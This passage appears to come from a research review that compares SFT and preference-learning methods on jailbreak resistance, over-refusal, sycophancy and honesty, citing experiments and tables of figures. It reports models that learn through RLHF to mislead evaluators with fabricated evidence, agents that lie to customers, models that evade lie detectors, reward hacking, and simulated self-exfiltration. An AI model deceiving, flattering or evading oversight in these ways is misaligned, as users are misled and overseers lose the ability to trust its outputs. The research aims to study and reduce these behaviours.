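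The choice of process still matters to a developer, because RLVR always trains on the model's own answers and ordinary SFT usually doesn't. An evaluator can infer that a model probably had narrow training with fixed prompts if it ignores a newly stated rule and keeps answering by an old one. But a model that follows the new rule could have learned to do so through RLVR or through SFT on an RLVR model's outputs, and the evaluator can't tell which from that behaviour alone.

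### From checkable answers to human preferences

The reinforcement learning in these experiments relied on answers that a program could check, so the results bear only indirectly on RLHF and on a model's values. RLHF uses a reward model instead, which can overrate some answers, and training may then strengthen them. In the card game, a program can check whether a model follows the changed rule because the prompt specifies what a king is worth, but no program can check whether a model has carried its honesty over correctly to a new situation.

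There is less evidence from preference training, and it is inconsistent. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments also favoured the model's own samples, but Kirk and colleagues' results on unfamiliar inputs were mixed.

Jin and colleagues' safety and TruthfulQA scores are the closest these experiments come to measuring values. The scores fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points during later SFT and mostly recovered with RLVR. Neither stage was meant to teach safety or truthfulness, so the scores show how well the model kept behaviour it already had. TruthfulQA is also closer to a test of accuracy than of honesty.

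## Training experiments on refusals under attack and after further training

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests with example refusals to imitate (SFT) or with pairs of answers in which the refusal is marked as better. Either method can bring harmful answers to undisguised dangerous requests close to zero. Models that then look equally safe may still differ in how they respond to disguised requests, how often they refuse harmless ones, and how well their refusals survive later training. Janiak and colleagues compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO, but their results can't be used to compare these methods with imitation, because their SFT model was trained without safety data.

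### The same harmful requests, taught two ways

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, came close to a matched comparison. They trained three finished chat models on 4,000 jailbreak samples (harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals), using either SFT on safe answers or DPO on pairs of safe and harmful answers. They did this both by training all the weights and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The table gives the LoRA results. Attack success is the percentage of disguised requests from WildJailbreak, a separate set, that got a harmful answer.

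| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before training | 40.1 | 18.3 | 56.7 |
| Attack success after SFT | 7.8 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| Attack success after DPO | 29.4 | 11.2 | 40.0 |
| MT-Bench chat score after SFT | 7.64 | 7.31 | 6.20 |
| MT-Bench chat score after DPO | 7.71 | 7.58 | 6.53 |

The two Qwen models have almost the same chat score, but the DPO model gave harmful answers nearly four times as often. The size of that gap depends on the training settings. When Mou and colleagues trained all of Qwen's weights, DPO lowered attack success to 16.0% with a chat score of 7.64, the same chat score as LoRA SFT. All three models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the experiment shows what each method adds to existing refusals rather than how well it creates them.

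Two other groups found preference learning far more robust than SFT, but neither trained both methods on the same data. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested four base models on plain harmful requests and 20 kinds of attack. For Llama 3.1 8B, average attack success was 9.2% after safety SFT and 1.0% after safety SFT followed by DPO. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 30.2% and 3.8%. The DPO stage added further training on adversarial prompts. The results show that this helps, but SFT on the same prompts might have helped too, as it did for Mou and colleagues.

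The ranking also varied with the type of request. Hu and colleagues trained another version of Llama 2 7B by SFT on safety examples with written reasoning. It gave harmful answers to 14.1% of plain requests, compared with 6.6% for the DPO version. For requests in other languages, the reasoning version gave harmful answers to 7.8% and the DPO version to 26.4%.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared SFT, SFT with written reasoning, and ORPO, which was the least safe of the four preference methods in Janiak's tests. They measured wrongful refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In each cell below, the first figure is attack success on WildJailbreak and the second is the percentage of XSTest prompts refused:

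| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO has the lowest attack success in every column. The higher proportion of safety data in its training could explain much of this lead. The SFT models trained on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples, while ORPO used about 11,000 prompts from a safety dataset, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched.

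The two kinds of SFT can be compared more fairly because they share an objective and a set of prompts. Adding reasoning barely changed attack success on WildJailbreak but greatly reduced wrongful refusals, to almost none in Gemma. Imitation therefore does not inevitably cause excessive refusal.

### Refusing harmless requests

The evidence on which method causes more wrongful refusals is inconsistent. *Suan* (2026), which proposes an alternative to DPO, reports that standard DPO-style methods often make models refuse too much. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that whether SFT or DPO causes more wrongful refusals depends on the base model. They trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA, once by SFT and once by DPO. Both versions gave harmful answers to 17.0% of requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, but the SFT version refused 18.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts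 and the DPO version only 2.8%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the DPO version refused more of the harmless prompts, 34.8% compared with 28.4% for SFT.

The two methods used different safety datasets, so neither gap can be attributed to the training objective alone. Another of the paper's Llama models was trained with the same SFT data and loss, but training updated only a small, randomly chosen part of the network. It gave harmful answers to 18.9% of the HarmBench requests and refused 2.8% of harmless prompts, almost the same rates as the DPO model. An evaluator who treated frequent refusals of harmless prompts as a sign of SFT would have misclassified it.

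Even the ranking by harmful answers depended on the test. For Mistral, the SFT version gave far fewer harmful answers than the DPO version on HarmBench (0.6% against 16.4%), but more on XSTest's own harmful prompts (40.0% against 26.5%). These figures come from single runs. When Yu and colleagues repeated two of their other SFT methods with four seeds each, the standard deviation on HarmBench was between 2.4 and 7.0 points, so the exact tie on Llama may be partly luck.

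### Equal refusal rates, different results under attack

In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) trained two models that score alike on one group of safety tests but differently on another. Both started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to answer harmful requests readily, and both were trained on the same 1,600 harmful prompts. One received 800 steps of DPO, with the official Llama chat model's answers as the chosen responses and the starting model's answers as the rejected ones.

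The other model first had SFT on 500 examples, which taught it to draft an answer, criticise the draft and write a revision. It then had 100 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO. A judge model rated each answer's helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the basic reward was the lower of the harmlessness score and the average of all three. An answer that scored 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness would earn −0.5, even though its average was 0.5.

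| | DPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on six general safety sets | 18.4% | 18.7% |
| Harmful answers on HarmBench's attack suite | 43.0% | 51.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.5% | 0.7% |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would call the models equally safe, since chance could easily produce a gap of 0.3 points over 16,236 prompts. With only the second row, they would prefer the DPO model wherever users are likely to attack it. With only the third, they would prefer the GRPO model for ordinary users and might blame DPO for wrongful refusals that mostly came from the starting model, which already refused 5.0% of the same harmless requests. DPO added 1.5 points, while GRPO, whose reward included helpfulness, removed most of the wrongful refusals.

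The other two rows also need care. One of the seven parts of the HarmBench suite contains plain requests with no attack, and the DPO model already did better there, with 49.7% harmful answers against 60.3% for the GRPO model. Much of the gap may therefore come from the choice of requests rather than resistance to attacks. On one type of attack the order reversed, with 80.3% for DPO and 52.6% for GRPO. The scoring also affected the result, because the GRPO model's answers counted as harmful if it skipped the revision, while harmful text in its drafts didn't count. The tie is less exact than it looks, because the GRPO model gave fewer harmful answers on five of the six general sets, by more than 20 points on two of them.

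Two models from Nguyen and colleagues' experiment show the same thing with simpler scoring. On StrongREJECT, a mixture of plain and disguised requests, Qwen3 gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time after SFT with reasoning and 3.8% after ORPO. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 36.6% and 18.8%. A developer who tested only on StrongREJECT would have had no reason to prefer either model.

### Why refusals might be shallow

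A common explanation for weak refusals is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) traces this idea to Qi and colleagues, who published it in 2025. A model's probability for a whole answer is a product of its probabilities for each token:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a model with no safety training will probably continue with a refusal. So training can make refusals likely by raising the probabilities of only the first few tokens. A model trained this way is unlikely to switch to a refusal if its answer begins some other way. This reasoning applies to both SFT and DPO, because in both a refusal differs most from a harmful answer at the start.

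Hu and colleagues suggest that refusals are also shallow in that they don't depend on reasoning. They disabled the parts of several models that seemed most important for reasoning. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations could then no longer tell true answers from false ones, but it could still separate safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly. This shows that the models still represented the difference between safe and unsafe answers, but it doesn't show how they decide to refuse.

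A second explanation is that the methods change the model by different amounts. Mou and colleagues measured the change in each weight matrix as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. DPO changed the weights substantially less than refusal SFT did, and it also changed the internal activations less. Mou and colleagues think these smaller changes are why DPO preserved general abilities better and improved safety less.

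The form of the DPO loss may explain this. If $m$ is the margin multiplied by $\beta$, the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, with slope $-(1-\sigma(m))$. The slope is −0.5 at the start of training, when $m=0$, but only −0.018 once $m$ reaches 4, so by then the pair barely affects the model. By contrast, SFT keeps pushing the model towards the exact wording of the example refusal even after it has learned to refuse.

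But the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. LoRA changed most layers more than full training did, yet it preserved general abilities better. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the direction of LoRA's changes, which overlapped little with the main directions of the original weights.

Nguyen and colleagues also computed a "refusal direction" for each model, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. For all three base models, the direction after SFT was closer to the direction after ORPO than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning to the examples changed how the models represent refusal more than switching from imitation to preference learning did.

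### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model for their own purposes, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave two chat models extra safety training with either 256 or about 10,000 examples. Every version then gave no harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions. Next they fine-tuned all the weights on 100 ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca:

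| Harmful answers after 100 ordinary examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 safety examples | 85.7% | 72.4% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 59.6% | 67.5% |

Four models with the same perfect score had become unsafe to different degrees. The versions with more safety data stayed somewhat safer, including when the ordinary examples came from another dataset. The method used for the later training mattered more. With LoRA, the rates were 24.5% and 11.0% for Llama and below 3% for Qwen.

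The models had kept the ability to refuse. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. When Guo and colleagues made the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples begin every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", its rate of harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% with no further training. This fits the idea that refusal depends heavily on an answer's opening tokens.

Copying the final layer's activations from the safe Llama model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusing over complying at the first token. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those activations almost completely determine the first token.

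Training a model to refuse partway through an answer doesn't necessarily make the refusals last through further training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a version of Gemma 2 9B refused 90% of the time when given the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After 50 steps of supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, it refused only 10% of the time.

Guo and colleagues' main results don't compare refusals learned through SFT with refusals learned through DPO. To compare them, researchers would train copies of one base model by each method until the copies refused equally often, then fine-tune both on the same harmless data with several seeds. An evaluator could do the same fine-tuning on any two models whose weights are available, but not through a chat interface alone.

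A capability score may not show that a trained behaviour is disappearing. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied two versions of Qwen3 32B that other researchers had trained to follow a set of principles. They measured how often each version took severely harmful actions in simulated scenarios, such as copying itself out without permission. One version had only had SFT on answers written by Claude. The other had been trained on documents about the principles before SFT. Both then had more SFT on Qwen's own answers to ordinary prompts.

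During this later training, both versions' scores on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, recovered from an earlier drop while their harmful actions became more frequent. At the worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, compared with 39% for the version that had also trained on documents. If the original model had misbehaved in 50% of scenarios and training had lowered that to 5%, these losses would bring the rates back up to about 45% and 23%. (The 50% and 5% are invented.)

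In a separate experiment, mixing Qwen's own answers into the SFT from the beginning preserved both the GPQA score and the trained behaviour, while adding them afterwards restored the score but weakened the behaviour. Each version was run once, and the behaviour was not refusal. All the training was SFT, so the result doesn't show whether behaviour learned through preference learning would last longer. De la Fuente and Conmy consider SFT important in its own right, partly because a comparison of SFT-only and production Gemini models traced many safety-related behaviours to pretraining and SFT.

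## Training experiments on sycophancy and honesty

Developers deliberately put refusals of dangerous requests in the training data, but training can also teach models to flatter or mislead users, which hardly any developer intends. The cause could be the training objective, the people or models that judge the answers, or the models that wrote those answers. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models that silently override parts of a task, notes that separating the effect of an algorithm from that of the signal it learns from would require training several algorithms on identical data. Few experiments on sycophancy or honesty come near that standard, and many only compare one model before and after a round of RLHF.

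### One dataset, eight objectives

Blank and colleagues came closest. They trained the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B with eight different objectives, using the prompts and answers from Olmo's own DPO data, and compared the results. They measured sycophancy by how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. To choose the questions, they ran 49 models on 14,042 candidates and kept 1,000 of the 1,032 that every model answered correctly. These questions are mostly easy, so difficulty can't explain much of why models abandoned their answers.

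The 11 objections in the main test range from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake, and none names another answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model abandoned. APO-Zero, APO-Down and IPO are also methods related to DPO.

| Further training of the SFT checkpoint | Objection names no answer | Objection names a wrong answer | Replies with no readable choice |
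|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 97.5 | 1.8 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3 | 98.2 | 0.0 |
| DPO (the official checkpoint) | 31.6 | 96.7 | 6.1 |
| APO-Zero | 32.4 | 97.8 | 10.7 |
| KTO | 33.6 | 98.6 | 13.9 |
| SimPO | 39.2 | 96.9 | 7.4 |
| IPO | 42.4 | 98.1 | 27.2 |
| ORPO | 44.1 | 93.0 | 0.1 |
| APO-Down | 44.5 | 94.1 | 48.9 |

DPO raised the rate from about 12% to 32%, and it was 33% after the RLVR stage that followed. SFT on the same chosen answers raised it by 9 points, compared with 19 for DPO. All six other objectives that contrast good answers with bad ones raised it at least as much as DPO, but the figures for IPO and APO-Down are less reliable because many of the replies from those models contained no readable choice.

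The starting checkpoint, prompts and chosen answers were the same throughout, so this experiment isolates the objective unusually well. SFT used five times DPO's learning rate, so its results are unlikely to be due to its updates being too small. The methods still differed in one way, because the contrastive ones also learned from the rejected answers, which SFT never saw. Each model comes from a single run, so the figures don't show how much the rates would vary with the seed.

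On MMLU, the large set of exam questions that the test draws from, the SFT-trained copy scored 58.0% and the DPO model 57.5%. The two models look equally capable, but one gave way to users 1.5 times as often as the other. An evaluator would notice this difference only by choosing the right objections. When the user named a wrong answer, every model in the table gave way between 93% and 99% of the time, and the difference disappeared. Even among the 11 objections in the main test, the DPO model's rate varied from 0% on one to 92% on another.

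### How two teachers make a sycophantic student

Half of Olmo's DPO data prefers Qwen3 32B's answers to those of the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on only that half produced a sycophancy rate of 38.1% (the paper's main text gives 35%). In most of the other half, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models, and DPO on those pairs produced a rate of 21.1%.

Qwen3 32B gives way only 13.6% of the time, so the student ended up far more sycophantic than the model whose answers it learned to prefer. It seems to have learned in which direction the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones and then gone well past the preferred model, as happened with section headings under DPO. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that Qwen3 0.6B's answers were preferred, the student's rate fell to 0.6%, the same as Qwen3 0.6B's own rate.

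They argue that the form of the DPO loss explains this. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two answers to the same prompt, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is, by Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward $\log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore high for anything $C$ writes more often than $R$ does, whether or not it makes the answer better. The ideal DPO model's probability for each answer is then the starting model's probability times $(p_C(y)/p_R(y))^{1/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

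The effect is easy to calculate if a model facing an objection can only give way or hold firm. Qwen3 32B gives way about 23 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B and holds firm 0.87 times as often. With $\beta=2$, chosen for illustration, training multiplies the odds of giving way by $\sqrt{23/0.87}$, or about 5. A model that gives way 12.5% of the time before training would do so about 42% of the time afterwards, or about 3% with the labels swapped. The real models ended at 38.1% and 0.6%.

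The calculation applies only to prompts like those in the training data, which contains almost no users objecting to correct answers. For the effect to appear in the test, the network has to become more like $C$ and less like $R$ in general, including in situations where training included no examples of either, and the calculation does not show that this happens.

Blank and colleagues tested the idea by having nine models from three families write new answers to the same prompts, then training 15 more students on different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2=0.76$). Three pairs of teachers, each used in both orders, show how well the rule works:

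| Chosen answers from (own rate) | Rejected answers from (own rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3 32B (13.6) | 0.6 |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1) | 17.9 |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4) | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3) | Qwen3 4B (6.7) | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7) | Qwen3 14B (5.3) | 6.6 |

The Olmo 2 pair supports the rule. The smaller model is more sycophantic, and preferring its answers made the student more sycophantic than preferring the larger model's did. The last pair contradicts the rule. Qwen3 14B gives way slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, so preferring the 14B model's answers should have lowered the student's rate, but the rate almost doubled.

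A difference in the teachers' size or quality may therefore matter as well. The pairs that include Qwen3 0.6B can't separate the two explanations, because they have both the largest differences in sycophancy and very large differences in size. These pairs also produce most of the correlation, since the published rates give an $R^2$ of only about 0.2 for the ten pairs without that model. There is very strong evidence that the choice of teachers matters, but weaker evidence that their sycophancy ratio is the reason.

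Swapping the labels does not fix the problem. The student that preferred the tiny model's answers scored 39.3% on MMLU, down from 56.3% before training, partly because many of its answers were too wordy for the scorer to identify a choice.

The effect of DPO on sycophancy also depended on the data in Tülu 3 8B. The official DPO stage used answers from a mixture of models, rated by GPT-4o, and sycophancy fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. When Blank and colleagues applied DPO to the same SFT checkpoint with the same prompts, but with answers written by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, sycophancy rose to 27.0%.

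The sycophancy rate is a poor guide to how a developer trained a model. Students trained with DPO from the same checkpoint and on the same prompts had rates from 0.2% to 38.1%. The copy trained only by SFT had a rate of 21.3%, near the middle of that range.

### Why reading the data doesn't help

A developer might try to catch the problem in advance by looking for sycophantic examples in the preference data. Blank and colleagues looked and found none of the kind they were testing for. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with more than one turn. Among these, they found 11 in which a user corrected the model on a fact. In those 11, the chosen and rejected answers both did what the user asked and differed only in quality.

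They then had a language model judge the whole dataset for agreement in general. In pairs where just one answer endorsed the user's belief, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time when the belief was false and 87.3% of the time when it was true. On its face, the dataset trains a model to correct users who are wrong.

Filtering the training data didn't reduce sycophancy either. Blank and colleagues measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the sycophancy test, ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched that change, and removed the top 60,000. They also used a different method to select the 25,000 pairs expected to encourage giving way the most, but under Olmo's training settings these had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs.

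The rate rose with the amount of training data, from 14.3% with 10,000 random pairs written by the two Qwen models to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. This fits the idea that each pair contains a little evidence about which teacher is which, and that no small group of pairs contains most of it.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire reproduced the effect. They had a language model look for sycophantic answers in the same data. It flagged fewer than 1% of the examples, and more of the rejected answers than the chosen ones. Removing 30,000 pairs that their own detector picked out lowered sycophancy only slightly.

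Changing the training worked much better. A direction in the SFT checkpoint's activations separates sycophantic replies from others, and the modified DPO training penalised the model when the margin between chosen and rejected answers depended on that direction. The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of DPO's benchmark gains, while its sycophancy stayed near the level of the SFT checkpoint. The method also worked on Olmo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. DPO can therefore improve a model without making it much more sycophantic, even with data that produce sycophancy by default.

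### When people and judges reward agreement

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like to hear that they are right and preference learning passes this on to models, though *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) places its origin before preference learning. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded answers in three large datasets of human comparisons to measure how far people's preferences favour agreement. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by people in five countries.

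The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had stated a fact correctly. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned against it by 2.3. A developer could therefore get different amounts of sycophancy from the same algorithm by using different preference data.

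Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using a language model as the judge. They looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers, and wrote scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed versions. Both groups had the same objective, so the experiment isolates the effect of the reward. That effect was small, even though the researchers had chosen values likely to encourage sycophancy.

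A model can also become more sycophantic without any outside feedback. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, for example across several samples or several wordings of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but only a quarter of the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy. On average, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama base models and fell by 0.2 in the chat versions. Africa and Mani credit RLHF with protecting the chat versions, but these had also been through SFT, so the comparison can't show which stage was responsible. When they trained each model on one of its own ordinary answers to each prompt, with no scoring or selection,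 sycophancy barely changed. This suggests that selecting or refining the answers strengthened sycophancy.

### More convincing without being more accurate

Feedback can reward a model for sycophancy towards a user who has already taken a position, and also for misleading someone who has none. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the latter with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used SFT to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. They then trained each further with PPO.

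For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and one to people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed its two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests. The evaluators didn't know which model they were judging, and had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program.

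| | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the errors people usually check for. A benchmark based on human votes would have counted these changes as improvements.

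These figures only compare models before and after RLHF, so they don't show whether DPO, or SFT on answers that the same evaluators liked, would have had the same effect. The time limit also mattered, since evaluators could not carefully read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in 3 minutes. Persuasive mistakes are not necessarily dishonest, because the model may have treated its wrong answers as true in other settings too.

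Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, came closer to measuring dishonesty by controlling what the model knew. Their models acted as shopping assistants for a user who wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the matter open. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for users' immediate satisfaction:

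| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues checked whether the model had become confused about the facts by comparing its claims with its beliefs. To measure its beliefs, they asked it separate multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each statement being true. Their "Bullshit Index" is $1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims.

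For example, suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.1. If it claims that only the first two are true, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims that one of the unlikely statements is true, the index rises to about 0.42. If it claims the opposite of its estimates, that only the two unlikely statements are true, $r$ is −1 and the index is again 0, so the sign of $r$ matters too. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, which means the model's claims followed its probability estimates less closely. The estimates themselves changed much less.

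Satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of answers after RLHF got the top rating. Four kinds of misleading language became more common too, including vague qualifiers and true statements that leave out the important part. They rose by 27% to 58% in the shopping scenarios but by only 8% to 10% across a broader set of 100 assistant roles. An evaluator who didn't know what the reward was might therefore see only a modest change.

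This experiment also compares behaviour before and after training. It shows what a reward for immediate satisfaction can do, but a different reward might have had a different effect. Even a reward meant to favour honesty can fail. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that a model trained on preferences labelled with a lie detector's help may become honest or learn to evade the detector.

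### SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same lies

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares three training methods on one test of honesty. The model acts as a customer-service agent whose customer is owed something, such as a refund to their card. The researchers first ask the model neutrally what the customer is owed, and count the case only if it answers correctly. The model then talks to a simulated customer under a private instruction that favours the company's interest but never mentions lying. A judge model looks for false claims and must quote each one.

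Llama 3.1 8B lied in 51% of these conversations. The researchers trained copies of it to bring about either the outcome owed to the customer or the one the company preferred. For SFT, they kept sample conversations that ended in the desired way. For DPO, they used pairs, and for GRPO, the model held new conversations and earned a reward for the outcome. The table shows the change in the lie rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

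| | Trained towards what the customer is owed | Trained towards what the company prefers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −11 (−18 to −3) | +1 (−8 to +9) |
| DPO | −5 (−14 to +2) | 0 (−8 to +8) |
| GRPO | −2 (−10 to +6) | +2 (−6 to +10) |

Only SFT towards the customer's outcome produced a clear change. The SFT and DPO estimates differ by only 6 points and their intervals overlap heavily, so this result does not show that SFT teaches honesty better than DPO. The researchers made 14 such comparisons, including some with a second reward and a second model. If none of the training had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about an even chance of at least one result this clear.

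The design nearly isolates the effect of the training objective, since SFT and DPO used the same model's conversations and the same measure of success. But the three methods differed in how strongly they trained the model. SFT used a learning rate 20 times DPO's and 100 times GRPO's, GRPO ran for only 50 steps, and the researchers didn't tune these settings. There were also fewer examples of the outcome the company preferred, which occurred in only 10% of the original model's conversations, than of the outcome the customer was owed, which occurred in 49%. The small changes may mean that the methods hardly affect honesty, or that the training was too light to affect it. Results on the second model, Qwen3.5 27B, were too uncertain to show which, with changes between −4 and +3 points and intervals more than 30 points wide.

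Counting lies can miss changes in how often they succeed. In a further experiment, SFT on conversations selected for either lying or honesty by the agent didn't clearly change the lie rate. But in a control condition without the company's incentive, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 77% after training towards lying and to 76% after training towards honesty. The increase is uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 63 points for training towards lying. Since the share rose in both cases, the increase probably came from training on such conversations at all, not from what the selection rewarded.

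## Sycophancy measured at each training stage of open models

Researchers designed the training experiments on sycophancy to isolate a cause. Another approach is to take a model that people use and test it after each stage of its training.

Most developers release only the finished model, or at best the base model as well, so outsiders can't measure sycophancy at each training stage. Exceptions that include intermediate checkpoints are Tülu 3, the OLMo models and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, among others. Consecutive checkpoints share a base model and all earlier training, so differences in pretraining can't explain a change in sycophancy between them.

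Differences between stages can't be attributed to the training method alone, because the data and training settings change along with the objective. Each stage also starts from the last, so these checkpoints can't show what DPO would have done to the base model, and if SFT has already raised a behaviour to 97%, later stages can barely increase it. Developers normally publish one run per stage. SmolLM3 is even harder to interpret, because its developers made the final model by merging the weights of its preference-trained checkpoint with those of one trained on long documents.

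### An old disagreement

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that results had conflicted for years before anyone tested whole sequences of checkpoints. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

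Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues published the best support for the usual explanation, that preference learning causes sycophancy. They found that five leading assistants were all sycophantic, and that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. Researchers took this explanation for granted in many later papers.

### Three benchmarks on three models

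*Don't Blame The Preferences* reports a direct test of that assumption on SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using three benchmarks:

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user urges a wrong one.
- The Perez benchmark, from the 2022 study, gives the model a user's biography and opinions and asks which side of a question it takes. A score of 50% is neutral.
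- ELEPHANT measures how often a model's advice comforts the user, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise.

The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as sycophantic. The preference method was DPO for OLMo and Tülu, and APO, a related method, for SmolLM3.

| | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
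| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
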